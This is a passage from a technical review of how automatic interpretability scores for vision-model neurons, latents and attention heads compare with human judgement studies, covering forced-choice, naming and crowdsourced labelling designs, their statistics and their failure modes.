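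Descriptions paired with images from other latents had an average plausibility of 0.19, and the highest scores were around 0.35, so the models' scores of 0.25 to 0.27 are roughly in the middle of the usable range. Using CLIP as the judge could favour CLIP's own latents, but six alternative judges gave broadly similar results. A different limitation is that plausibility uses only top images, so "animal" would still look plausible for the neuron that fires only for pets.

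### Rating a component as clear

The simplest design asks people whether a component is interpretable. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no special knowledge of mechanistic interpretability spent about two hours looking at visualizations of latents and neurons and answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for each. The researchers had made the same ratings themselves and recruited the students to reduce the influence of their own expectations.

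This design has no right or wrong answers, so there is no chance level. One participant may say "Yes" whenever the pictures look alike, and another only after finding a precise rule. A researcher can estimate how lenient participants are by mixing in sets of randomly chosen images. If participants say "Yes" to 20% of the random sets, a component type with 30% "Yes" answers scores only slightly better than random images. The random sets also check attention, and repeating a few components would test whether each participant answers consistently.

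A three-option scale can produce a ceiling effect when the model is good, because many components may get "Yes" from everyone and the ratings can't separate them. A finer scale helps only if people use its steps in the same way.

People can carefully rate a component as clear and still misunderstand it. In the naming test, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence of the six models, but it came last for pointing and agreement and second to last for plausibility. People evidently found its latents clear but misread them. Confidence was more useful in the forced-choice study, where high-confidence answers about photographs were more often correct for almost all models. For synthetic images, this was true of at most two models. A clarity rating is therefore a poor substitute for a test that compares people's expectations with the component's activations.

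### Checking a description against images

Researchers often already have a description and want to know whether it is right. Many earlier studies showed people a neuron's top images and asked how well the description matched them. This method can show that a description doesn't fit some of the top images, but not that it is too broad, as "animal" was for the neuron that fires for pets.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses images from the whole activation range instead. A worker sees a phrase such as "ground beetle" and 15 images, and selects every image that contains one. The instructions suggest an image search for anyone who doesn't know the term. Workers never see the neuron's activations. The researchers then correlate the presence of the concept with the activation across the probe set. A correlation of 0 means the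 phrase doesn't help predict the neuron's activation.

This directly tests whether a person who follows the label would sort images as the neuron does. It would also reveal the broad labels that help some heads get a high CCS. For example, a sensible worker given the label "Visual" would select all 15 images every time, and answers that never vary cannot correlate with any component's activations.

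The obvious obstacle is cost. Three workers labelling all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for one neuron and one phrase. A small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because most concepts are rare and the sample may contain no beetles at all. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use SigLIP to guess which images contain the concept, and sample most heavily where both the guess and the activation are far from their averages. More precisely, the probability of choosing image *i* is proportional to

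|*ā*ᵢ × *ĉ*ᵢ + 0.001|

where *ā*ᵢ is the activation and *ĉ*ᵢ is SigLIP's guess, each standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The small constant gives nearly every image some chance of selection. To undo the deliberate imbalance, each image's contribution to the estimate is divided by how over-represented it is. If an image is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as it would be under random selection, it counts one twentieth as much. For the same accuracy, this needs about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling.

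Workers also make mistakes. One trial used 300 images, nine workers per image, and five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as lizards. About 13% of the answers were wrong. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 images out of 10,000 contain a beetle, workers with this error rate will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others.

To combine the answers, the researchers use Bayes' rule, which weighs them against how likely the concept was to begin with. Suppose two workers both say that an image contains a beetle. If only 1% of images do, the probability that they are right is

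(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

If SigLIP's initial estimate had been 50%, the updated probability would be 98%. Starting from SigLIP's estimate reduced the number of answers needed by another factor of five. The trial used clear concepts, so the 13% error rate is probably too low for vaguer descriptions.

Together, the two methods reduce costs by a factor of about 150. The main study used 90 images and two workers per image, at $0.72 per neuron-description pair, so 1,000 pairs cost $720. The researchers estimate that simpler methods would cost $108,000 for the same accuracy. Labelling every image for all 1,000 pairs would cost around $600,000.

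The study compared five automatic ways of describing neurons, on 100 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer:

- Linear Explanations looks for concepts that fit the whole activation range. The version in this test used SigLIP and gave each neuron a single concept.
- CLIP-Dissect picks the best match from a large vocabulary with the help of CLIP.
- MAIA is a language-model agent that can examine, generate and edit images.
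- INVERT picks the class label, or group of classes, that best separates activating images from the rest.
- Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe the top images.

The table shows the average correlations. The "people only" columns use the assumption that every concept is present in 1% of images, while the "with SigLIP" columns start from SigLIP's predictions.

| Method | ResNet-50, people only | Transformer, people only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | Transformer, with SigLIP | Average |
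|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. It may have had an advantage, because SigLIP helped produce its descriptions and also helped choose the images and combine the answers. Its lead on the transformer is 0.05 with SigLIP's guesses but only 0.03 without them, and the standard errors without them are nearly 0.02. The order of the last three methods is uncertain, because their averages are almost equal and Describe-and-Dissect does much better on one model than on the other.

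All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.24 means the description accounts for about 6% of the variation in activation. The correlations are low partly because workers can only say whether a concept is present, while activations vary in degree, so even an ideal description would correlate below 1. Label noise lowers them further. Many of these neurons probably have no good short description, which may also lower the correlations.

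Some tests in which people judge a given description are much smaller. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports two studies on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Fifteen people checked the links between images and concepts that the labelling procedure relies on, and six checked the interpretations of parts of a circuit (a group of components that work together). A check by six people can catch obvious mistakes, but one or two lenient raters can change the result considerably. Showing people the proposed interpretation also encourages them to accept it, so a good test would mix in interpretations of other components.

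### Predicting responses with and without an explanation

Prediction tests can also involve more than choosing between two images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts a procedure developed for language models. The adapted version divides each image into a grid of patches, and a captioning model describes each patch. A language model receives the captions and activations for five of a latent's top-activating images and infers what the latent responds to. It uses that explanation to estimate the activation, from 0 to 10, of every patch in five other top-activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

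Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a user study to validate the score. People could do both steps themselves, first naming a latent and then predicting its activations on patches. This test would measure how well an explanation helps people predict activations, so a vague name would be of little use. It would be slow, though, because participants would have to estimate a value for every patch of every image.

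Random estimates give an expected correlation of 0, but a person could score higher without understanding the latent. Half of the test images are top images, which may contain similar objects, and marking those objects could be enough for a positive score. For example, if a latent responds to car wheels, someone who marks the whole car will get some credit.

A comparison group would show how much an explanation improves people's predictions over what they would have guessed anyway. One group would make predictions after reading the explanation, and another would make the same predictions without it. A third group could read an explanation of another component, because reading any text might make people pay closer attention. The control experiment on elimination is similar, since it keeps the new images the same and removes only the informative examples.

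This comparison would be more informative about a CCS label than a test with top images. If people who read "Locations" predict a head's responses better than people who read another head's label, the label has helped them. People who do well after seeing only top images may have learned something from the images that the label leaves out.

### Adapting the tests to attention heads

No published experiment appears to measure how well people interpret single attention heads in a vision model. Searches of arXiv find only expert feedback on visualization tools. For *AttentionViz* (2023), researchers showed four experts a tool that displays attention patterns, along with some of the researchers' findings, and then interviewed them. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) also reports experts' comments on a tool for inspecting heads. Such feedback can help developers judge whether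 a tool is useful, but neither study tested whether the experts could correctly predict or name what an unfamiliar head does.

Forced choice, pointing and naming all need top images, so the way a researcher ranks images for a head changes what the test measures.

Images can be ranked for a head by the length of its output vector after subtracting the head's average output. This length measures how much the head contributes, regardless of direction. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) uses this kind of ranking for neuron-head pairs. For a location head, the top images might include a beach, a mountain village and an airport. Participants would have to notice that all are distinctive places, which makes this a demanding test of whether the head has a visible theme. The head's output for the weak images would be close to its average, so participants would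 learn less from them than from a neuron's weak images.

Ranking images by the product of the head's output with a phrase's direction gives more uniform top images. Madasu and colleagues (2024) used single heads to retrieve images for a text, and report that a location head and a colour head retrieved matching images. But a test based on this ranking measures how well people understand one direction of the head's output. People could do well on a separate test for each of a head's five phrases without seeing what the phrases have in common.

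A test could also avoid ranking. A participant could see a reference photograph and two others, and decide for which of the two the head's output is closer to its output for the reference. This uses the whole vector and keeps the chance level at 50%. To stop people from succeeding through general resemblance, the researcher would have to choose photographs for which the head's output and the whole model's output give different answers. For a colour head, the reference might be a red car, and the other two a red flower and a blue car. Someone who picks the blue car is judging by general resemblance and has not understood the head.

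Showing participants the head's text descriptions instead of images would directly test the material the CCS is based on. The test's usefulness would depend heavily on the pool of phrases from which the descriptions are drawn. In the neuron-attention paper, TEXTSPAN's descriptions of one head included "salford", "jcpenney" and "chattanooga". A participant would have trouble predicting anything from these words, even if the head's top images had an obvious theme.

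The last choice is whether to show participants an attention map, which marks the patches from which a head takes information. Experts who tried *VisQA* (2021), a tool for a model that answers questions about images, unanimously called the attention heat map its most useful feature. Such maps could help participants ignore irrelevant backgrounds, but they do not show what the head extracts from a patch. For example, two heads may both attend to a dog's face, with one passing on its colour and the other its species. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) instead produces a separate heat map for each CLIP head that depends on a chosen text, such as "dog" or "car". In a naming test, however, a map made for the word "dog" may steer people towards that answer.

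In a forced-choice test, maps should appear only on the examples. If the new images had them too, a participant might pick the one with the more sharply focused map. Running the test with and without maps would show whether the maps improve people's predictions or only their confidence.

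## Studies that compared automatic scores with people

Several research groups have compared automatic scores with people's answers. Their studies cover neurons, channels or sparse-autoencoder latents, but not attention heads. The studies differ in the tasks people did and in whether the researchers compared whole models, single components or single answers, so a high correlation in one study can mean much less than a similar correlation in another.

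### Agreement across models and across single units

The largest comparison uses the forced-choice scores in IMI, each based on about 30 people. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS for the same units. When they averaged each score over all the tested units of a model, the two averages had a Pearson (linear) correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.94 across models. Across individual units, both correlations were 0.80.

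An automatic score's model averages can agree closely with people's even if the score is useless for telling units apart. Suppose the models' averages have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the units within each model have a standard deviation of 15 points around its average. Suppose an automatic score has the same spread and matches every model's average, but is unrelated to the differences between units of the same model. With 84 units per model, the correlation would be about 0.90 across models and 0.10 across units. The differences between units nearly cancel out in the averages, but they make up most of the variation when units are compared individually.

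This effect appears in real data when the similarity model changes. With LPIPS, the correlation was only about 0.5 across units but still 0.98 across models. With DISTS, another measure of how alike two images look, it was 0.70 across units and 0.99 across models. Judged by the model averages alone, all three versions would have seemed equally good.

The correlation across models may also partly reflect task difficulty. It covers 14 experimental conditions rather than nine, because two of the models appear in several settings. The extra five are presumably the harder versions of the task, in which people did much worse. If people's accuracy was close to 80% in each of the nine standard conditions and around 65% in each of the other five, a score that only separated easy tasks from hard ones would already have a Pearson correlation of about 0.93 with that accuracy.

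The Spearman correlation is harder to explain in this way. A score that separated the two groups and ordered the members of each at random would get about 0.69 on average, well below the reported 0.94. Even if all the remaining disagreement were among the nine standard conditions, the MIS and human rankings of those nine would still have a correlation of about 0.77. The MIS therefore probably ranks the models in roughly the same order as people do, although most of the differences between those models are too small to be statistically significant.

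The unit-level correlation of 0.80 is close to 0.82, the estimated maximum given the noise in the human scores. That maximum implies that scores from two separate groups of 30 people, tested on the same units, would have a correlation of about 0.67 (0.82²). The MIS thus predicts one group's scores better than the scores of a second group of the same size would.

That maximum is only approximate. According to the paper, the researchers simulated new answers from each unit's human score and correlated them with the MIS. This would add noise to scores that are already noisy, so the correlation should be below 0.80. They may instead have simulated the answers from the MIS, treating it as the true human score. A maximum of 0.82 is still plausible, because 30 answers per unit and an average accuracy of 80% would produce it if the units' true scores had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage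 points.

The MIS also tracked the human averages across models when the examples were synthetic images, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a Spearman correlation of 0.88, without any new adjustment. These correlations again compare averages, so they don't show that the score can identify which units have helpful synthetic images.

The correlation that matters depends on how researchers use the score. Claiming that one model has more interpretable components than another requires evidence that model averages agree with people, but using a score to pick out interpretable components requires agreement for single components, preferably within one model. The correlation of 0.80 pools units from all the models, so it doesn't measure how well the MIS ranks the units of any particular network.

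### Choosing units by score before testing people

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the MIS to make predictions about units that nobody had tested. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 such units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both models, while the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in one and 0.59 in the other. They then recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk to do the same forced-choice task.

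People did best on the units with the highest scores, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on the randomly chosen units from IMI. Both differences were significant, and the human scores were close to the predicted values. This is strong evidence because the researchers made their predictions before collecting the data, and made them about new units. It also makes it unlikely that the original result came from fitting the score to IMI, though that risk was already small because the researchers had adjusted only one constant.

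The correlation across the new units was 0.85 (Pearson) or 0.81 (Spearman). It would be wrong to conclude that the MIS did better here than in IMI, because picking extreme cases raises a correlation. If *r* is the correlation among all units and *u* is the spread of the score in the selected group divided by its spread among all units, the correlation in the selected group is

*r*′ = *r u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

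This formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere. If picking the extremes doubled the spread, a correlation of 0.5 among all units would rise to 0.76, and the 0.85 among the extremes would correspond to about 0.63 among all units. The true figure may well differ, because the formula ignores the fact that scores near 100% can't vary much. Still, the experiment is better evidence that the MIS can find very clear and very unclear units than that it can rank the many units in the middle.

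The researchers selected units that already differed and didn't change the networks, although they call the experiment a causal intervention. Some other property of those units could therefore explain both the automatic score and people's accuracy. To intervene, researchers would need to change a network so that its units score higher, for example through training, and then test whether people understand the new units better.

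### Predicting people's choices trial by trial

Klindt and colleagues had earlier used the IMI data to support their interpretability index. They simulated the forced-choice task, with LPIPS as the similarity model, and checked whether the simulation chose the same image as people on each trial. They didn't compare the index itself with the human scores.

The researchers report the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC reached 0.71 for the early layers of a ResNet-50 and was lower for the later layers. They describe the automatic measure as a good first proxy for human perception, with room for improvement.

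An AUC of 0.71 could arise even if LPIPS had little in common with human perception. People and the similarity model have the same task, picking the image that activates the unit more, so they will often agree because both are right. If each were right on 80% of the trials and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 68% of trials, and the AUC would also be 0.68. It would be more informative to look only at the trials that people got wrong and test whether the similarity model made the same mistakes.

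This test also differed greatly from how the researchers used the index. The index measures how similar a neuron's top five images are to each other, while the test measured how close a new image was to a set of examples. People judged only neurons, from a network trained on ImageNet. The researchers applied the index to a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, and used it to compare neurons with directions found by clustering. Nobody has shown that neurons with a higher index are easier for people to interpret. The nearest evidence is the correlation of about 0.5 for the LPIPS version of the MIS, which uses the same kind of similarity in a different formula.

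### Comparing sets of images

Pach and colleagues ran a study to test their monosemanticity score. Participants saw two grids of 16 images, each showing the top-activating images of a different component, and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each of 1,000 such questions, and the majority decided. The 71 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who received $0.02 per answer. Half of them gave 24 answers or fewer, and one gave 205.

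The participants judged only the images, and could have answered the same question about any two sets of photos. They didn't see any new images or heat maps, and they didn't have to predict or name anything. The study therefore tests whether the score matches people's impression of how similar a component's top images are, which is closest to the clarity sense of interpretability. The test is still meaningful because the score came from all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, while the grids showed images from the training set.

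The researchers chose the pairs so that small and large differences in score were about equally common. The table gives the agreement rates from the paper's appendix.

| Difference in score | Pairs | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 114 | 93% |
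| 0.6 to 0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 63 | 100% |

Some figures in the paper's main text differ from those in the appendix. For the smallest differences in score, the main text reports 55.7% agreement, which fits the appendix. For the largest, it reports 93.5%, compared with 100% in the appendix. It also reports 79.0% agreement overall if all differences in score are equally common, while the nine rates in the appendix average 82%. The main text may count answers differently. In both sets of figures, agreement rises with the difference in score.

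For differences below 0.1, the 56% agreement isn't clearly better than guessing, because the margin of error with 126 pairs is about nine percentage points. Such small differences are common in practice. In one of the study's autoencoders, the latents' scores averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these scores were normally distributed, about a third of random pairs would differ by less than 0.1, and overall agreement for random pairs would be roughly 68%. The figure of about 80% depends on the study's deliberate mix of small and large differences.

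The study also can't show whether the score ranks ordinary neurons correctly. The original CLIP neurons have almost identical scores, so a pair of them always falls into the group with the smallest differences. A pair with a large difference must include a high-scoring latent, but the other component may often have been an ordinary neuron. Some of the agreement could then arise because people find the images for latents more uniform than those for neurons, rather than because the score ranks latents correctly. Separate agreement rates for pairs of latents would show whether this happened, and could be calculated from the answers, which the researchers planned to release as a benchmark.

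The score agreed with people on about 81% of all 1,000 pairs, whether its similarity model was DINOv2 or CLIP. The two versions have very different baselines, but the baseline doesn't affect which of two components scores higher. In the MIS comparison, results varied widely between similarity models, perhaps because the task was to predict the scores of randomly chosen units. A test is easier when many of its pairs contain components that differ greatly, so several similarity models may pass it.

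### Rating single concepts

The evidence for the C²-score comes from a study that wasn't designed to validate it. *FaCT* tested whether people found its model's latents more interpretable than the ordinary channels of a similar network, and whether heat maps helped. Thirty-eight volunteers rated concepts from 1 to 5 after looking at the ten top images for each. The researchers then correlated each participant's ratings of concepts from a late layer with those concepts' consistency scores.

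All 38 Spearman correlations were positive, with 33 above 0.4 and 20 above 0.7. According to the paper, a study designed for the C²-score could provide further insight.

Each correlation is based on few concepts. The study divided 460 questions among ten groups of participants, so each person answered 46, of which about 23 concerned a late layer. With 23 concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant, and a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.86. The 38 results also aren't independent. The roughly four participants in each group rated the same concepts, so a set of concepts that happened to suit the score would have raised several correlations at once.

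Pooling two kinds of component, latents and channels, could also have raised the correlations. The late-layer questions included 100 latents, each shown once with heat maps and once without, and 30 channels from the comparison network. The analysis covers the "late-layer concepts" that participants saw, which could mean both kinds. Latents had much higher ratings and consistency scores than channels, so pooling them would produce a positive correlation even if scores and ratings were unrelated within each group.

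An average participant saw about 20 late-layer questions on latents and three on channels. If the three channels came last on both the score and the ratings, and everything else was random, pooling them with the latents would give an expected Spearman correlation of 0.34. If the analysis included only the questions with heat maps, there would be ten latents and three channels, and the expected correlation would be 0.54. Pooling could therefore explain why all the correlations are positive, and perhaps why many exceed 0.4, but it is less likely to explain 20 correlations above 0.7. Reporting the correlations for latents alone would show how much pooling contributed.

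The wording of the question may also have made people's ratings agree more closely with the score. The instructions asked participants to rate "how interpretable and consistent" they found each concept, and consistency is what the score is meant to measure. A participant could give a high rating because the highlighted regions looked alike, without being able to say what the concept was. Participants also learned from the examples in the introduction what the researchers considered interpretable. A separate naming or prediction task would have tested understanding more directly.

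The researchers chose the concepts at random, so the result doesn't come from picking extreme cases. Some features of the study would have lowered the correlations. For example, the score always uses heat maps, but participants saw many of the latents without them. The published correlations don't cover the early layers, where heat maps raised ratings the most, by about half a point on average. Some early concepts, such as upward-facing curves, became clear to participants only with the maps. The C²-score might do well on these concepts because it compares only the active regions, but this is untested.

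### Null results and restriction of range

In IMI, two plausible predictors, the sparseness of a unit's activations and the contrast within its activation map, did not predict people's scores. This null result is informative because IMI covers 767 units, chosen without regard to these properties. In a sample of that size, even a correlation of about 0.07 would be statistically significant. Noise in the human scores weakens correlations, but it still allows them to reach 0.82, so it couldn't have hidden a strong relationship.

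A null result is much weaker evidence when the sample is small and specially selected. Bocini's master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025), studied ten neurons from one layer of a CLIP model. He chose them because they were highly selective, meaning that they respond much more strongly to images of one concept than to other images. His selectivity score runs from 0.5, when a neuron's activations for the two groups of images are the same on average, to 1, when they don't overlap. All ten scored almost exactly 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.00023.

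Bocini compared selectivity alone with the average of selectivity, causal impact and robustness. Causal impact measures how far CLIP's image vector moves when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled. Robustness measures how stable the neuron's response is under noise and other small changes to the images. The average explained about 20 percentage points more of the variance in human recognisability than selectivity did.

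Annotators saw single images, some of them distorted or synthetic, and typed two nouns for the main object, person or text. A neuron's human score is the share of its strongly activating images in which annotators recognised the intended concept. This measures recognisability rather than understanding of the neuron, because annotators didn't have to work out what the images had in common or predict the neuron's response to a new one.

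Selectivity's weak result is an example of restriction of range. A score that is nearly the same for every neuron can't explain differences between them, even though it may be useful in a wider sample. The formula for extreme groups also applies when the range is narrowed. If selectivity had a correlation of 0.8 with recognisability among all 2,560 channels in the layer, and the ten chosen neurons had only a tenth of the full spread in selectivity, the correlation among those ten would be about 0.13. The thesis shows that selectivity can't rank neurons that are all extremely selective, but not that it is uninformative in general.

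Ten neurons are also too few to show that the composite is better. If selectivity explained none of the variance in the human scores and the composite explained 20%, the composite's correlation with the human scores would be 0.45. With ten neurons, an unrelated score would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.25 to 0.84.

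This version of the composite, which Bocini calls "human-free", still depends partly on the annotators, because its robustness part uses only altered images that they could still recognise. The same human answers therefore influence both sides of the comparison. To avoid this, one could calculate robustness on all the altered images, or use one group of annotators to select the images and another to measure recognisability. Sampling neurons at random from the layer would also remove the restriction of range.

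### The comparisons side by side

The table lists what people did in each comparison and what the researchers correlated. For the MIS, the first figure is the Pearson and the second is the Spearman correlation.

| Score | Component type | Human task | Sample | Level of analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIS | Neurons and channels | Choose which of two new images activates the unit more | 767 units in nine models, about 30 people per unit | Averages for 14 conditions | 0.98 and 0.94 |
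| MIS | Neurons and channels | Same forced choice | The same 767 units | Single units | 0.80 and 0.80, with an estimated maximum of 0.82 |
| MIS, units chosen by score | Units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 | Same forced choice | 42 highest and 42 lowest units per model, 236 people | Single units, extremes only | 0.85 and 0.81 |
| LPIPS similarity, used to support the interpretability index | Units in a ResNet-50 | Same forced choice | Human answers from IMI | Single trials | AUC up to 0.71 in early layers, lower in later ones |
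| Monosemanticity score | Neurons and latents | Choose the more similar and focused of two image sets | 1,000 pairs, 71 people | Pairs of components | Agreement from 56% for small differences to 93.5% or 100% for large ones |
| C²-score | Late-layer latents, possibly pooled with channels | Rate a concept from 1 to 5 | 38 people, about 23 late-layer questions each | Each participant's ranking | All correlations positive, 33 above 0.4, 20 above 0.7 |
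| Sparseness and local contrast | Neurons and channels | Same forced choice as for the MIS | 767 units in nine models | Single units | No meaningful relationship |
| Selectivity, compared with a composite | CLIP neurons chosen for high selectivity | Name the main content of an image | 10 neurons | Single neurons | Composite explained about 0.20 more variance |

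## How a score and human understanding can come apart

A score can agree well with people on average and still be badly wrong for certain kinds of component. Some components that people misread score high, and some that people would easily understand score low.

### High scores for components that people misread

Many scores use only the images that activate a component most. If the component also responds more weakly to other things, the score won't reflect those responses, and a person who looks at the same images won't see them. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced the labelling method of the same name, sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for the most interpretable neurons in two image classifiers. The labels fit the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed rather different things. Labels for colours and other simple features fit those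 wider ranges better.

Some of this drift would occur even with a perfect detector. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, or 0.1% of the total. If a neuron responded to only one class, its top 50 images would all belong to that class, and the images ranked below them would barely activate it. Researchers therefore need to check how strongly those lower-ranked images activate the neuron as well as how they rank.

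*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) describes a suitable test. It measures what percentage of images showing the labelled concept activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and what percentage of other images do. Suppose these are 90% and 5%, and 1% of all images show the concept. Then only about 15% of the images that reach the threshold show the concept. The five images that activate the neuron most could still all show it, and a score based on those five would then be excellent.

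A similarity model may also group images by something that people don't notice. Suppose a component responds to photographs taken with a flash. The model might place these photographs close together, while a person sees a cake, a dog and a wedding guest and can't say what they have in common. Researchers can find such cases by mixing the component's top images with random ones and asking people which belong together. Recomputing the score with a second similarity model is easier, but both models may rely on the same feature that people don't notice.

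*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor an outside similarity model. The score therefore doesn't depend on one model's measure of similarity, but it also leaves out the only part of the calculation that could reflect what people see.

### Controls with random weights

Even an untrained component can respond to a narrow set of inputs. Every direction in a network's activation space has some inputs at its extreme, and these inputs may resemble each other because the network preserves similarities already in the data.

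*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares automatic interpretability scores for trained and randomly weighted language models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the activity of the random models produced latents that scored surprisingly close to those from the trained models. One explanation in the paper is that a random network can preserve or even amplify the sparse structure of its inputs.

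Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the passages that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the latent, half of which did. Latents from a normal autoencoder averaged 0.90 on this test.

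In one control, the directions that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activity had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These latents averaged 0.88. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some real feature, while unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional space usually have a cosine of only about 0.02. The autoencoder could also learn when each latent should activate.

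Another control kept the random directions that determine when a latent activates fixed, so the autoencoder could learn only the activation thresholds and the directions for rebuilding the activity. About 30% of these latents still scored above 0.7. Together, the two controls show that a high score is weak evidence of learned structure, but that training does make a difference.

The test makes high scores fairly easy to get. Suppose a latent activates on one passage in 1,000, and its description fits all of those passages but also 10% of the others. On a test set where half the passages activate the latent, someone who follows the description will be right 95% of the time. But in ordinary text, for every passage that activates the latent, about 100 others would fit the description without activating it.

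No one appears to have published comparable scores for sparse autoencoders on vision models with random weights, or for CLIP's attention heads. The closest result in vision is that the colour-dependent units of the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance on the MIS, on average.

People may still understand a component that scores high in a random control, as they could with those units. The control matters when researchers take a high score as evidence that the network has learned a meaningful concept.

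One could test the CCS by replacing each head's output with a random projection of CLIP's image vector that has the same number of dimensions as that output, then running TEXTSPAN, the labelling and the judges as usual. If many of these artificial heads scored 4 or 5, a high CCS would be poor evidence that a real head specialises in anything.

### Training a component to score well

When researchers train a network or autoencoder to raise a score, the score may rise for reasons that don't help people understand the model. Pach and colleagues didn't train on their monosemanticity score, but their results show that a design choice can raise it while making something else worse. They varied *K*, the average number of latents that may be active per image, in an autoencoder on CLIP's last layer.

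| *K* | Variation reconstructed | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

With about one active latent per image (*K* = 1), the autoencoder has to represent a dog on a beach mostly as a dog or mostly as a beach. This makes the latents more uniform, but together they capture less than a third of the variation in the layer, so someone who understood every latent would still know little about most of what the layer encodes. All the latents in Pach and colleagues' user study came from autoencoders with *K* = 20, so it is unknown whether people find the latents at *K* = 1 clearer.

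The trade-off isn't inevitable. The reward that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added to training raised the monosemanticity score with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. For language models, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that changing the training loss to give more weight to features that seem to have a single meaning raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8%.

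A latent can also improve its score by becoming narrower. If a latent for dogs starts responding only to poodles, the images that activate it become more alike, although "dogs" was already easy to understand. People might then need a hundred latents to follow what one used to do.

A fair test would have people predict or name the latents before and after the change, using images from the whole activation range. An automatic check should use a different similarity model from the one used in training and compare autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well.

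### Low scores for components that people understand

Similarity scores are higher for concepts that look much the same every time. A component that responds to Paris might activate for the Eiffel Tower, a metro entrance and a café terrace. Another might respond to one thing resting on top of another, such as a cup on a table or a bird on a roof. Many people could probably name both concepts, but the images for each share little that a similarity model would detect. A component that responds to photographs of pizza and to the printed word "pizza" would score in between. If the average similarity is 0.7 between two photographs or two printed words, and 0.1 between a photograph and a word, an even mix scores about 0.4.

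A latent can also score low because its concept is broad. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals, with latents arranged in five levels. The few latents on the first level have to capture as much as possible on their own, and later levels add detail. The average score rose from 0.06 on the first level to 0.24 on the last, where the images for each latent also tended to come from more closely related species. A latent for birds, for example, would score low because herons and hummingbirds look different, though "birds" is an easy label. The user study didn't include these latents, so we don't know whether people would have understood the low-scoring ones.

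A small user study by Chiaburu and colleagues gives a more direct example. Participants described two latents and then estimated their activations on new images. Most participants correctly identified "branches" and "water". The latents came from a matching-pursuit autoencoder, which selects active latents one after another. The average monosemanticity score for this type of autoencoder was 0.015 or lower in all nine combinations of image model and dataset, though the two latents may have scored higher. "Water" might score low when the similarity model compares whole images, since the water may be a small part of a picture of a duck or a bridge.

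The participants were better at naming latents than at predicting their activations. The correlation between their estimates and the true activations averaged 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water". The language model Gemma, which worked from captions, reached 0.66 and 0.88. An automatic prediction score can therefore overstate how well people would predict activations, even for a latent whose name they know.

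Researchers can find components that are clear to people despite a low score only if they also test low-scoring components on people. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for two image classifiers, and people did worst on the units with the lowest MIS. Low-scoring units in those models were evidently not usually clear to people, though the study covered units rather than heads.

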